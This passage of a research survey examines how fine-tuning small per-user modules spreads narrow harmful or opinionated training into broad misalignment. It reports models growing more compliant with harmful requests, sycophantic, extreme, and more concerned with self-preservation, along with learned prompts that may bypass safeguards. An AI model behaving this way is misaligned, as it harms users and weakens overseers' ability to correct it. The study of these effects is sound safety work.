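The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also depend on whether incoherent answers are counted. Kaczér and colleagues' poster reports nearly the same misalignment rate for LoRA (1.90%) and full fine-tuning (1.87%) on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. But 18% of the LoRA model's answers were incoherent, compared with 67% of the fully fine-tuned model's. If all these figures are shares of all answers, the misalignment rate among coherent answers was more than twice as high for full fine-tuning (about 5.6%) as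 for LoRA (about 2.3%).

A low rank does not guarantee that an adapter is safe. Rank-1 adapters have made models from two families broadly misaligned, and rank 1 was the worst choice in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. Nobody can yet say which rank is safest for a new model and a new person's data. A provider that picked a small rank for its personal adapters would save storage, but it would still have to test what those adapters do.

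### Other kinds of small module

LoRA is one of several ways to add a small module to a frozen model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared rank-4 LoRA adapters, IA³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning on harmless training data. IA³ learns vectors that scale certain internal signals. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn vectors that go before the user's text, much like Cao and colleagues' personal prefixes.

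The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on ordinary conversations, and kept 235 fine-tuned versions after discarding those that had broken down. They gave each version 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, and an automated judge decided whether the responses were safe. This tests whether the effects of fine-tuning spread to how safely a model responds to harmful requests, whereas the emergent misalignment experiments mostly used harmless questions.

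Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points out of 100 across all the versions, which was not statistically significant. The methods differed greatly, however. LoRA and IA³ each improved safety in six of the 11 categories. Prompt-Tuning made it worse in seven, and P-Tuning made it worse in all 11. Taraghi and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank and the number of learned prompt vectors, which changed the size of the effects but not the broad pattern.

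Module size doesn't explain that pattern. Prompt-Tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds only a few vectors at the start of the input, so it should be among the safest methods if smaller modules are safer. IA³ is also very small, but it was the most stable of the four. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that learned prompts change how the model represents the whole input and may bypass its safeguards, though they did not test this explanation.

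The effect on safety also depended on the shared model. Llama's safety hardly changed under any method, while Gemma's fell in every category. Mistral's varied most, and it had started much lower, responding safely to 55% of the harmful requests, compared with 94% for Llama.

A module that preserves refusals can still affect how the model treats people. Taraghi and colleagues gave the same models short stories with questions the stories didn't answer, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at math. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and most of the models gave it less often after fine-tuning on harmless data. IA³ caused no significant decline. LoRA did worse than IA³ on these questions, even though both had usually kept or improved the models' safety.

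## Why training prefers a broad change to a narrow one

In principle, a rank-1 adapter could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but ordinary training seldom produces this result. Either the narrow behavior doesn't fit in a module that small, or it fits but training produces a broader change. A provider could address the first problem by using larger modules, but the second would require a different training method.

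In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) forced a model to learn only the narrow behavior, then compared it with what ordinary training produces. The narrow behavior does fit the training data. Their forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives the figures.

### Forcing a narrow solution

The researchers started with ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The adapted model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

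They then added a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other topics. Training now minimized

L(bad answers to medical questions) + λ · D(adapted model, original model)

The first term is the usual training loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on text about other topics, and λ is its weight. GPT-4o produced that text by turning each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a parallel example from another field, such as finance. The penalty covered both kinds of answer, so it discouraged the adapted model from giving bad financial advice a higher probability than the original did.

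With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but never gave misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked for a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector, each attached at layer 24 of 48.

The steering vector is the most surprising of the three because it is added to the activations in the same way for every question, so it can't separate medical questions from cooking ones. The frozen layers after it must make that distinction by responding differently to the same vector when the question is medical. Narrow misbehavior therefore needs very little capacity in the module, because the shared model can already recognize the topic.

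Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers at first, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers multiplied the trained parameters by a constant. These models had learned the general solution, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. Models trained with a strong penalty showed no general misalignment under the same scaling. A provider that tested a personal module only at its normal strength could mistake a suppressed general solution for a narrow one.

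The researchers found one other way to get a narrow solution, which was to train repeatedly on a few examples (about four for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one). The method worked poorly. The models gave bad medical advice much less often, some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, and training on five examples sometimes made the rank-1 model broadly misaligned.

### Efficiency and stability

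If both solutions exist, something must make training choose the general one. Soligo and Turner's team compared the two on efficiency and stability.

Efficiency means reaching a low loss with a small parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). The researchers scaled each finished module's parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. An adapter starts with no effect on the model and grows in small steps, so training probably sooner reaches a solution that works at a small norm.

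Stability means keeping a low loss when noise disturbs the parameters. If x is a trained matrix or vector and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

If y is as long as x, then at ε = 0.6 the module keeps 80% of x and adds noise 60% as long as x, so the test changes the module's direction but not its length. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three kinds of module.

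The researchers also started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and kept training on the same bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to the general solution. Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually made its misalignment narrow.

One commenter on the post found the difference in loss unsurprising, because the penalty adds a second objective to training, and optimizing for a second objective normally worsens results on the first. That seems right, and it weakens the efficiency comparison. The drift is harder to dismiss, because without the penalty, training could have improved the model on medical questions while keeping it narrow, but it didn't.

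Other attempts to find a narrow solution without explicitly training for one have also failed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which can move training from one solution to another. No run had clearly better general alignment than another while also having a similar or lower training loss. The largest gaps in alignment shrank as the researchers tested on more questions. They studied only one model and one dataset, so a better schedule may exist.

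### A gate that misfires

Oddly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical examples better than one that misbehaves only on medicine. Turner guessed in the comments that this is because the narrow model needs a gate, a rule that gives bad advice only if the question is medical. If the gate sometimes fails to activate on a medical question, the training loss for that question is very large.

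The loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. It is small when p is near 1 and rises steeply as p approaches 0. Suppose each medical question has one bad answer, and the gated model is better at giving it when the gate opens. The gate opens on 95% of medical questions.

| | Always misbehaves | Misbehaves if the gate opens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad answer, gate open | 0.80 | 0.90 |
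| Probability of the bad answer, gate shut | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| Average probability | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average loss | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The gated model gives the bad answer more often, but its loss is twice as high. The loss is 6.9 on each question where the gate misfires, and these few questions account for more than three quarters of the model's total loss. With these numbers, the gate would have to misfire on fewer than one in 58 medical questions to match the model without a gate.

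Another commenter asked why the gate would misfire. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and a gate could open whenever it was unclear whether a question was medical. That might let bad advice into an answer about a sore jaw, but it wouldn't lead the model to name Hitler as a dinner guest.

A third commenter replied that uncertainty in the gate is enough to raise the loss. A model that is 95% confident it should give bad advice would give the bad answer a probability of about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Its loss is 0.27, compared with 0.22 without a gate. This disadvantage is much smaller than the one in the table, and at 99.9% confidence it would almost vanish. It may still matter, because the training data contain only medical questions and a gate never lowers the loss on them. But I doubt that so slight a difference explains why training favors the general solution so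 strongly. It would help to know whether narrow models are less sure of their bad advice on borderline medical questions.

Turner's explanation also assumes that the model has a single mechanism for misbehaving in general. One reader thought this was the real puzzle, and compared it to a child who learns to punch doctors and then starts kicking cats. Someone replied that pretraining may explain this. In most text, a character who does one of these things tends to do the others, so it helps a model to represent villains as a type. Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues find that the general direction affects the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one does.

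Some evidence suggests that models have internal directions that affect behavior broadly even before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the activations of an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, as it read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated fields. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the model no longer learned the narrow behavior either, so ordinary training seems to use the same directions for both.

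Nadaf also looked for a pull towards broad misalignment in the first training step. A first step on insecure code favored misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more than a first step on the same code framed as educational material. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two had in common, and a step on harmless chat moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the insecure code did. I wouldn't put much weight on this as an early warning.

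The preference for broad solutions applies to good behavior as well as bad. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model trained on good behavior in health alone beat a comparable baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, many of which had nothing to do with health. A full explanation should account for both cases, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested.

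### How far the broad change reaches

Even broadly misaligned models answer most questions acceptably. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehavior declines with distance from the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and, before fine-tuning, measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

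That figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts, and grouping smooths out much of the variation, so distance would predict the answer to a single question less well. Distance also depends on format, not only subject. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer functions, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. On this account, the man's contempt for women would be most likely to appear when a question resembled his forum posts. It would be more likely to appear in advice about a family quarrel than in a recipe.

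Training can also reach something close to a narrow solution before a broad one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of 12 open models at intervals as they learned to write insecure code. The models that became broadly misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the researchers could detect the misalignment. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of their progress on the task. No saved copy had learned at least 90% of the medical task without also becoming misaligned.

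Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, because their test questions are about harm and safety, and reckless medical advice already involves both. The coding result fits the drift that Soligo and Turner's team saw after removing their penalty. A model can learn the narrow task first and then change more broadly if training continues. Some misalignment may have been present earlier but too slight to detect.

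In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary training choices change how much unsafe advice spreads to other topics for a given amount learned. They converted the rates of unsafe advice on the training topic and on another topic to a probit scale (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution), where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On that scale, the two rates fall roughly on a straight line, and its slope measures the spread.

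In Qwen2.5-14B, slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Weight decay, which discourages large parameters, also changed the slopes by at most 0.13. We would expect weight decay to have little effect if the narrow solution needs a larger norm, since it would hardly favor that solution.

Which layers were updated mattered more. Across five models trained on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself advice that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread to other topics almost one for one whichever layers they trained, which makes it harder to confine flattery to the subjects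 on which a user enjoys it.

Soligo had noticed something similar with single-layer adapters. At layers 29 to 31 of 48, training without any penalty sometimes produced a narrow solution, though the model didn't learn to give much bad medical advice. Rank-1 adapters in later layers didn't work at all.

### Mixing in good advice

The obvious remedy is to add examples of good behavior on other topics to the training data. By Turner's reasoning this should work well, because a model that always misbehaves would have a large loss on every good example, and a gate that limits the misbehavior to the narrow topic would lower that loss.

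When Soligo and Turner's team mixed bad medical advice with good advice from other fields, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the data bad. With less bad advice than that, it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broad misalignment well. To get general misalignment down to zero, the team had to use one part bad advice to 12 parts good, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that an internal signal associated with a toxic persona grew stronger with as little as 5% incorrect data.

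This is hard to reconcile with the gate account. With five good answers for every bad one, a model that always misbehaved would fit the data very poorly. The account could still hold if the model learns a gate but puts it in the wrong place. It might behave well in the fields that the good examples cover and still misbehave on questions that resemble neither kind of example.

Mixing worked much better for Kaczér and colleagues, who used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Adding 5% ordinary, harmless instruction data to bad medical advice cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 4.4%, while the model still gave bad medical advice 52% of the time. Their harmless data covered many kinds of request, which may be why so little was enough. Each figure comes from one training run.

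They also tried a divergence penalty, but computed it on the medical training data instead of on other topics. General misalignment fell to 1.6%, but bad medical advice also fell, from 51.7% to 35.8%, because a penalty on the training topic limits the change that training is meant to produce. The version that Soligo and Turner's team used penalizes change on other topics, so the model can still change on medicine.

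A low rate of misaligned answers to the standard general questions may be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

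The harmless recipes had taught the model to limit the behavior to certain contexts, but any mention of fishing triggered it, whether or not anybody had asked for a recipe. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code in the training data, it was still 22.3%.

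### What one user's examples ask for

These experiments can support optimism about personal modules. A small module doesn't force a user's values to spread to other topics, since a narrow solution fits in a single rank-1 adapter or even one steering vector. If the provider can specify which topics a preference shouldn't affect, training can keep it from affecting them.

Ordinary training on the man's posts does not constrain his adapter on subjects he never wrote about, so his contempt could also appear in recipes. Measured by efficiency and stability, general contempt may even be easier to learn than contempt limited to the subjects of his posts, though both measures come from experiments on plainly harmful advice.

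Unlike the 6,000 uniformly bad answers, his ten years of writing presumably include thousands of civil messages about trains, invoices and football. These would work like mixed-in good data, which should help with trains and invoices. But the fish recipes suggest that his assistant might still give him an ordinary recipe for roast chicken, then sneer when he mentions that it is for his wife's birthday.

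A provider would have to change the penalty before using it for him. Holding his module to the base model's behavior would bring back the long recipes and the coriander, so the penalty would have to compare his module with one trained without the contemptuous passages. The provider would then have to train two modules for every user, and somebody would have to go through each user's writing and decide which passages to leave out.

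## Whether personal preferences spread as harmful data does

The experiments with rank-1 adapters may have little relevance to ordinary users. Nearly all of them used training data in which every answer was harmful, often thousands of them. A user's data mostly reflects taste, style and opinion. A preference for concrete buildings, sentence fragments or lower taxes gives the model no example of harm, so it is unclear what harmful behavior the model could generalize from.

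If this objection is right, training a model on preferences should not change its answers to unrelated questions. Several recent experiments provide evidence on this, all using preferences that researchers chose or invented. In the most informative ones, researchers train two models on the same questions, in the same format, but with different preferences in the answers. If the two models then answer unrelated questions differently, a preference has spread. If both differ from the original model in the same way, the cause may be fine-tuning itself.

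### Unpopular tastes

Unpopular aesthetic preferences were enough to cause emergent misalignment in at least one case. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, began with models already misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking. When asked about art, music and atmosphere, these models stated preferences far more readily than GPT-4.1 and tended to favor things that most people dislike.

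Woodruff then tried the reverse, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on data in which a user asks an open question about aesthetics and the assistant names an unpopular favorite. The assistant never disobeys the user or harms anybody in these answers, and the prompts used to generate them never mentioned harm. The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the evaluations from Betley and colleagues' original experiments.

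Training on a matched dataset of popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused notably less misalignment than training on unpopular ones. So the effect doesn't come only from teaching a model to have favorites. Woodruff also wrote milder versions in which the assistant explains its preference at length, and unpopular tastes still caused misalignment. The results also held on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

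Woodruff took the tastes from a list of things that misaligned models had already shown a liking for, and Claude Sonnet 4 added more of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that the association between these tastes and misalignment works in both directions. It doesn't show that any unusual taste would have the same effect. The man's dislike of coriander is also a minority taste, but nothing suggests that misaligned models share it.

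One reader of the post suggested that the model might be playing someone who gives perverse answers to get a reaction. Someone who names a widely mocked band with a smirk is a different character from someone who sheepishly admits to liking it. The reader proposed training on sheepish answers, or on a setting where the unpopular taste is normal, such as a doom-metal forum. Another reader asked how to tell an evil answer from a merely unpopular one, and suggested testing the model on opinions that are ethical but unpopular. If the first reader is right, a user's sincere but unusual preferences are less dangerous than the same preferences offered to provoke. Woodruff's milder versions are some evidence against this, though a mild answer can still be perverse.

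### Political views from economics and music

Opinions are closer than tastes to the values that worry people. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers are all defensible and written in dry academic prose, on matters such as the best tax base. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers, then asked the copies about other subjects. A language model judged how far each reply leaned left or right.

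The table shows the change in lean from the original GPT-4.1. Negative numbers mean a move to the right. The "prompted" columns show results for the original model with five of the training examples in its prompt.

| Subject of the question | Right, fine-tuned | Right, prompted | Left, fine-tuned | Left, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
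| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The right-leaning model was trained only on economics, but it moved further on the environment. The two fine-tuned models were trained on the same questions in the same style, so the gap of nearly half a point between them on criminal justice must come from the slant of the answers. The lean was clearly not contained by topic. It also reached eight everyday categories, including holidays and food, so a user's politics could show up even in a recipe.

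The prompted results matter to a provider that could put notes about a user into the prompt instead of training an adapter. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting spreads values in the same direction as fine-tuning, only less strongly, but their numbers support this only for the left-leaning examples. With the right-leaning examples, the prompted model moved almost as far on economics as the fine-tuned one and hardly at all on other topics, even though it was prompted to keep the same values on every topic. A provider would want something close to this result. However, GPT-4.1 may drift left when a prompt encourages it to take positions, which would hide some of the spread from right-leaning examples and exaggerate it for left-leaning ones.

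Music preferences had a similar effect. In one dataset, the assistant answers 100 casual questions about songs and artists as a conservative, working-class American who prefers country. Two other datasets contrast a snobbish lover of classical music with someone who enjoys all kinds of music. The researchers tested for extreme views in two ways. They used 85 prompts that invite right-wing extremism, many of which push for it, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. They also asked eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", and the judge decided whether each answer was extreme.

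| Training data | Score on prompts inviting right-wing extremism | Extreme answers to neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0% |
| Economics, right | 0.28 | 28% |
| Economics, right, in an assistant's tone | 0.29 | 2% |
| Economics, left | 0.17 | 1% |
| Classical music | 0.31 | 7% |
| Classical music, in an assistant's tone | 0.32 | 12% |
| Country music | 0.65 | 51% |

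On the prompts inviting extremism, the balanced economics model scored the same as the right-leaning one. The rise from 0.09 to 0.28 therefore can't be due to the slant of the right-leaning answers, and most of it may come from fine-tuning on opinionated economics of any kind. The two models do differ on the neutral questions, where the balanced model scored 0% and the right-leaning one 28%. The 28% is imprecise because there were only eight questions (95% interval 7% to 48%), and the rate ranged from 0% for answers about women in leadership to 70% for answers about Jewish people.

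The country-music model's results are harder to explain away. The model gave extreme answers about women in leadership 6 times out of 20, and about Asian people every time. But its training data conveyed more than a taste for country music. One answer recommends songs for children with lyrics that "aren't filthy", and another complains that hip-hop doesn't feel real. Graham and colleagues wrote the answers to convey a social type, and the model seems to have filled in the rest of the stereotype.

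They also rewrote the economics and music answers in an ordinary chatbot tone without changing the content. For right-leaning economics, this nearly eliminated the extreme answers to neutral questions and weakened the general shift in lean. It made no difference on the prompts inviting extremism, and the classical-music model became slightly more extreme. Tone can evidently matter a good deal, but using an assistant's tone is not a dependable safeguard.

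Training on a person's style may change a model's behavior even when the text contains none of their opinions. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote accurate food safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, full of talk about purity and contamination, and trained a model on it. They then gave the model 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping their insulin. On a scale where 1 means the model fully pushes back, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A model trained on false advice in a similar voice scored 0.10. Personal adapters are supposed to learn style, and here the model also learned some of the behavior that usually accompanies the style.

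For food safety, the answers changed even on the control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, where the judge rated the wellness model 0.27 more credulous on a 0 to 1 scale. For economics, answers to the same questions barely changed, which Graham and colleagues take as a sign that the shift is ideological and not a side effect of fine-tuning. The contrast may partly reflect what the judge was rating. An answer about jigsaw puzzles is unlikely to sound left-wing, but it can easily sound gushing, which a judge could mistake for credulity.

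These shifts look smaller on a public survey benchmark that needs no judge, where the partisan score was 0.05 for the original model, 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. They were also smaller when the researchers trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3 12B, a much smaller open model. Its average change in lean was −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics, compared with −0.19 and +0.17 for GPT-4.1. Gemma's shifts were in the same directions but weak, and this experiment is the closest to what a provider would do with per-user adapters.

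Some of the spread may also be shallow. Models trained toward the political right preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, while models trained toward the left preferred the opposite. Political views have no bearing on which way to stir, so part of what the models learned seems to be an association with the word "right".

### Sports teams and learning to have opinions

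Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a preference with a much weaker political meaning. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on one question, "What's your favorite sports team?", with about a hundred different answers. One rank-32 adapter learned to name teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

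Two models with opposite loyalties answered nine questions about politics, each with a digit from 0 to 9. Their answers were similar, and both models became more favorable to gun rights and to abortion. Because of this similarity, the loyalties can't account for much of the change.

The fine-tuned models' answers did differ from the original model's. The original put more than 95% of its probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs widely. They sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, where the original was almost certain to give a 9, and they often gave the US immigration enforcement agency a 0, where the original gave a 5. When the models were asked to explain such ratings, their replies sometimes defended the rating, sometimes gave another number as the intended one, and sometimes made no sense. For example, the coastal model's explanation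 for its full support for abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

Terry offers two explanations that don't involve sports. The original model normally responds that it has no personal opinions, and training on a hundred blunt answers may have taught it to express them. Or the training may have damaged the model, making the odd ratings noise. A control dataset with the same format but no regional pattern would help distinguish these explanations from an effect of the teams.

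Learning to express opinions could also explain the balanced economics model's score on prompts inviting extremism, and perhaps any misalignment that remained after training on popular tastes. Training a personal adapter to judge as its user does would teach the model to take sides, whatever the user's opinions were.

### How much comes from training as such

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, care for the user and willingness to comply with harmful requests. For each trait, they trained a rank-32 adapter on 50 answers that display it, then scored the model on all 24. They also tried prompts and reinforcement learning, and used three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. To make traits comparable, they converted the judge's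 scores to log-odds and divided by each trait's standard deviation, so a shift of 1 is one standard deviation.

On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the targeted trait. This held for both large and small models and for every method, including prompts. That suggests it was luck that right-leaning economics examples in a prompt barely affected other traits.

Much of the spillover didn't depend on what the training was about. The average shift in a trait across all the other training runs predicted its shift in a given run with a rank correlation of 0.58, without using any information about the training data. Hunter and colleagues call this common movement "drift". On average, training made Qwen3.5-9B show less care for the user (−0.99) and comply more with harmful requests (+0.56).

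They also trained on answers that display no particular trait. This moved the same two traits in the same directions, but only by −0.34 and +0.15. So drift comes partly from any fine-tuning and partly from training on strongly expressed traits, whichever they are. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was towards the pretrained model (the correlation across traits was 0.88), as if fine-tuning had undone some of the training that turned that model into an assistant.

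For containment, drift matters more because it can weaken the assistant's safety than because it can spread particular topics. An adapter trained on the man's posts could make the assistant more compliant with harmful requests even if the provider removed every contemptuous passage, and so could the adapter of a user with no objectionable views. The personalization tax on reward models follows a similar pattern.

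Some admirable traits had worse side effects than drift alone would explain. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average across the three models, and punitiveness by 0.62. Training a model to claim sentience raised its concern for self-preservation by 1.10. The cooperation figure is less striking given the drift of 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, and each combination of model, trait and method had only one run. Still, a provider can't assume that a pleasant user's adapter will be safe.

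Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found a more reassuring pattern for most pleasant values. They sorted existing preference data by the values the answers express, such as empathy, honesty or humor, and trained rank-4 adapters to favor one value at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also instructed each model to express the value.

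When the researchers gave these models 500 harmful instructions, those trained on empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before, and those trained on violence or deception refused less often. Training on creativity reduced refusals the most, and a screen for harmful values would probably miss it. Training on any of the 15 values made the models more validating and more likely to express empathy. An assistant could therefore become more flattering whatever values its user holds, even without a reward model that scores agreement highly.

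The adapters may have little to do with how far the preferences spread. In texts about political issues, the three fully trained assistants expressed the target value about 3% of the time before training and about 4% after it. The instruction alone raised this to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and weaker penalties generally produced stronger expression of the value. At the penalty strength that Arora and colleagues mostly used, thousands of comparisons barely taught a finished assistant the intended value, and a preference that an adapter has hardly learned won't spread far.

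### Whether a provider could predict the spread

A provider could accept some spread if it could predict which other behaviors a user's preferences would affect. The best predictor Hunter and colleagues found was how a different model changed when trained on the same data, which gave a rank correlation of 0.71. This doesn't help with per-user adapters, because it requires training another adapter for every user. Instructing the same model to display the trait, without training, gave a correlation of 0.58.

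Simpler prediction methods did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35 after reading the descriptions of the traits and the test questions. Correlations between similar traits in people gave 0.32, but failed badly for cooperation, because cooperative people are usually kind and the models trained on cooperation became less kind. Asking the models to predict their own changes gave 0.24.

Graham and colleagues recommend putting examples in the prompt as a low-compute preview of fine-tuning. This gave 0.67 for the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.16 for the assistant version. In their own experiments, the preview missed nearly all the spread from right-leaning economics. A provider that relied on it would have approved the model that volunteered extreme views in 28% of its answers.

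In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal representations of values can predict how training on one value affects others. They trained four open models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution separately, and measured how the training changed the models' choices in dilemmas that set two values against each other. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other (a correlation of 0.05). A better method compared the model's activations on answers that follow a value with those on answers that oppose it, then measured how closely the resulting directions matched between values. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45, while a perfect measure of similarity would have reached 0.89.

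A written profile of the man's preferences would therefore be a poor guide to what his adapter might do. Predictions based on the model's activations would be better, though still wrong much of the time. Developers also want all of these values, so the method may work differently for an unwanted one such as contempt.

A model's sycophancy on one topic is a good predictor of its sycophancy on others. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their line relating the two rates on four of their five models, then used it to predict the fifth. The typical prediction explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy on other topics, compared with 67% for unsafe advice. A provider could therefore test a user's adapter for sycophancy on a single topic and estimate fairly well how sycophantic it is on others. The same test would be less reliable for a trait that spreads unevenly.

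### Why good character seems harder to spread

Developers who want a trait to spread often complain that it doesn't. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic likewise says that training on demonstrations of good behavior is often not enough.

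We can't conclude that a user's preferences would also stay narrow, because researchers and developers judge spread by different standards. Researchers say misalignment has spread broadly when a model gives misaligned answers to 16% of unrelated questions, but a developer would say honesty had failed to generalize if the model were honest in only 16% of unrelated situations. Both descriptions fit a change that reaches many topics and affects a minority of answers on each. Such a change would break containment by topic, even if each recipe had only a small chance of including a sneer.

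The kind of data also matters. According to Anthropic, good behavior carried over better when the training explained why some actions were better than others or described Claude's character in more detail. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably improved scores on tests that did not resemble them. Ten years of forum posts contain many reasons and stories as well as opinions, and in that respect they resemble the training whose effects spread, although they describe the man and not the assistant.

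### From laboratory data to one person's writing

None of these experiments trained a per-user adapter on the writing of a real person with objectionable views and then tested it on unrelated topics. Personalization studies train adapters for real users, but their benchmarks reward imitation and mostly stay within one task. Generalization studies do test models on unrelated questions, but the models are trained on data that researchers wrote or sorted to display a single trait. Connecting the two would require training two adapters for each of many real users, one with the objectionable passages and one without, and comparing their answers on other topics.

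Until then, any estimate depends on how a person's data differs from the data used in experiments. The most obvious difference is the amount. Graham and colleagues used 50 to 200 examples and Hunter and colleagues used 50, while the man has ten years of posts. More data could strengthen whatever the adapter learns, but it also covers more subjects, leaving fewer for the model to guess about.

The man's data is also mixed. When Graham and colleagues combined their economics answers with an equal number of neutral answers about programming and everyday tasks, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned measurably left in all ten political and social categories, while the right-leaning model still leaned measurably right in only two. If one in twenty of the man's posts contains contempt, his data is much more diluted than theirs. But the neutral answers were in an assistant's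 voice and his civil posts are in his own, so those posts may not counteract his opinions in the same way.

His tone is further from an assistant's than the tone of academic economics is, which probably makes matters worse. Presenting his posts in training as someone else's text may help. When Betley and colleagues attributed insecure code to a second user instead of the assistant, most of the misalignment disappeared. But the man wants an assistant that judges as he does, and a provider can't easily give him that while teaching the model that the opinions belong to another speaker.

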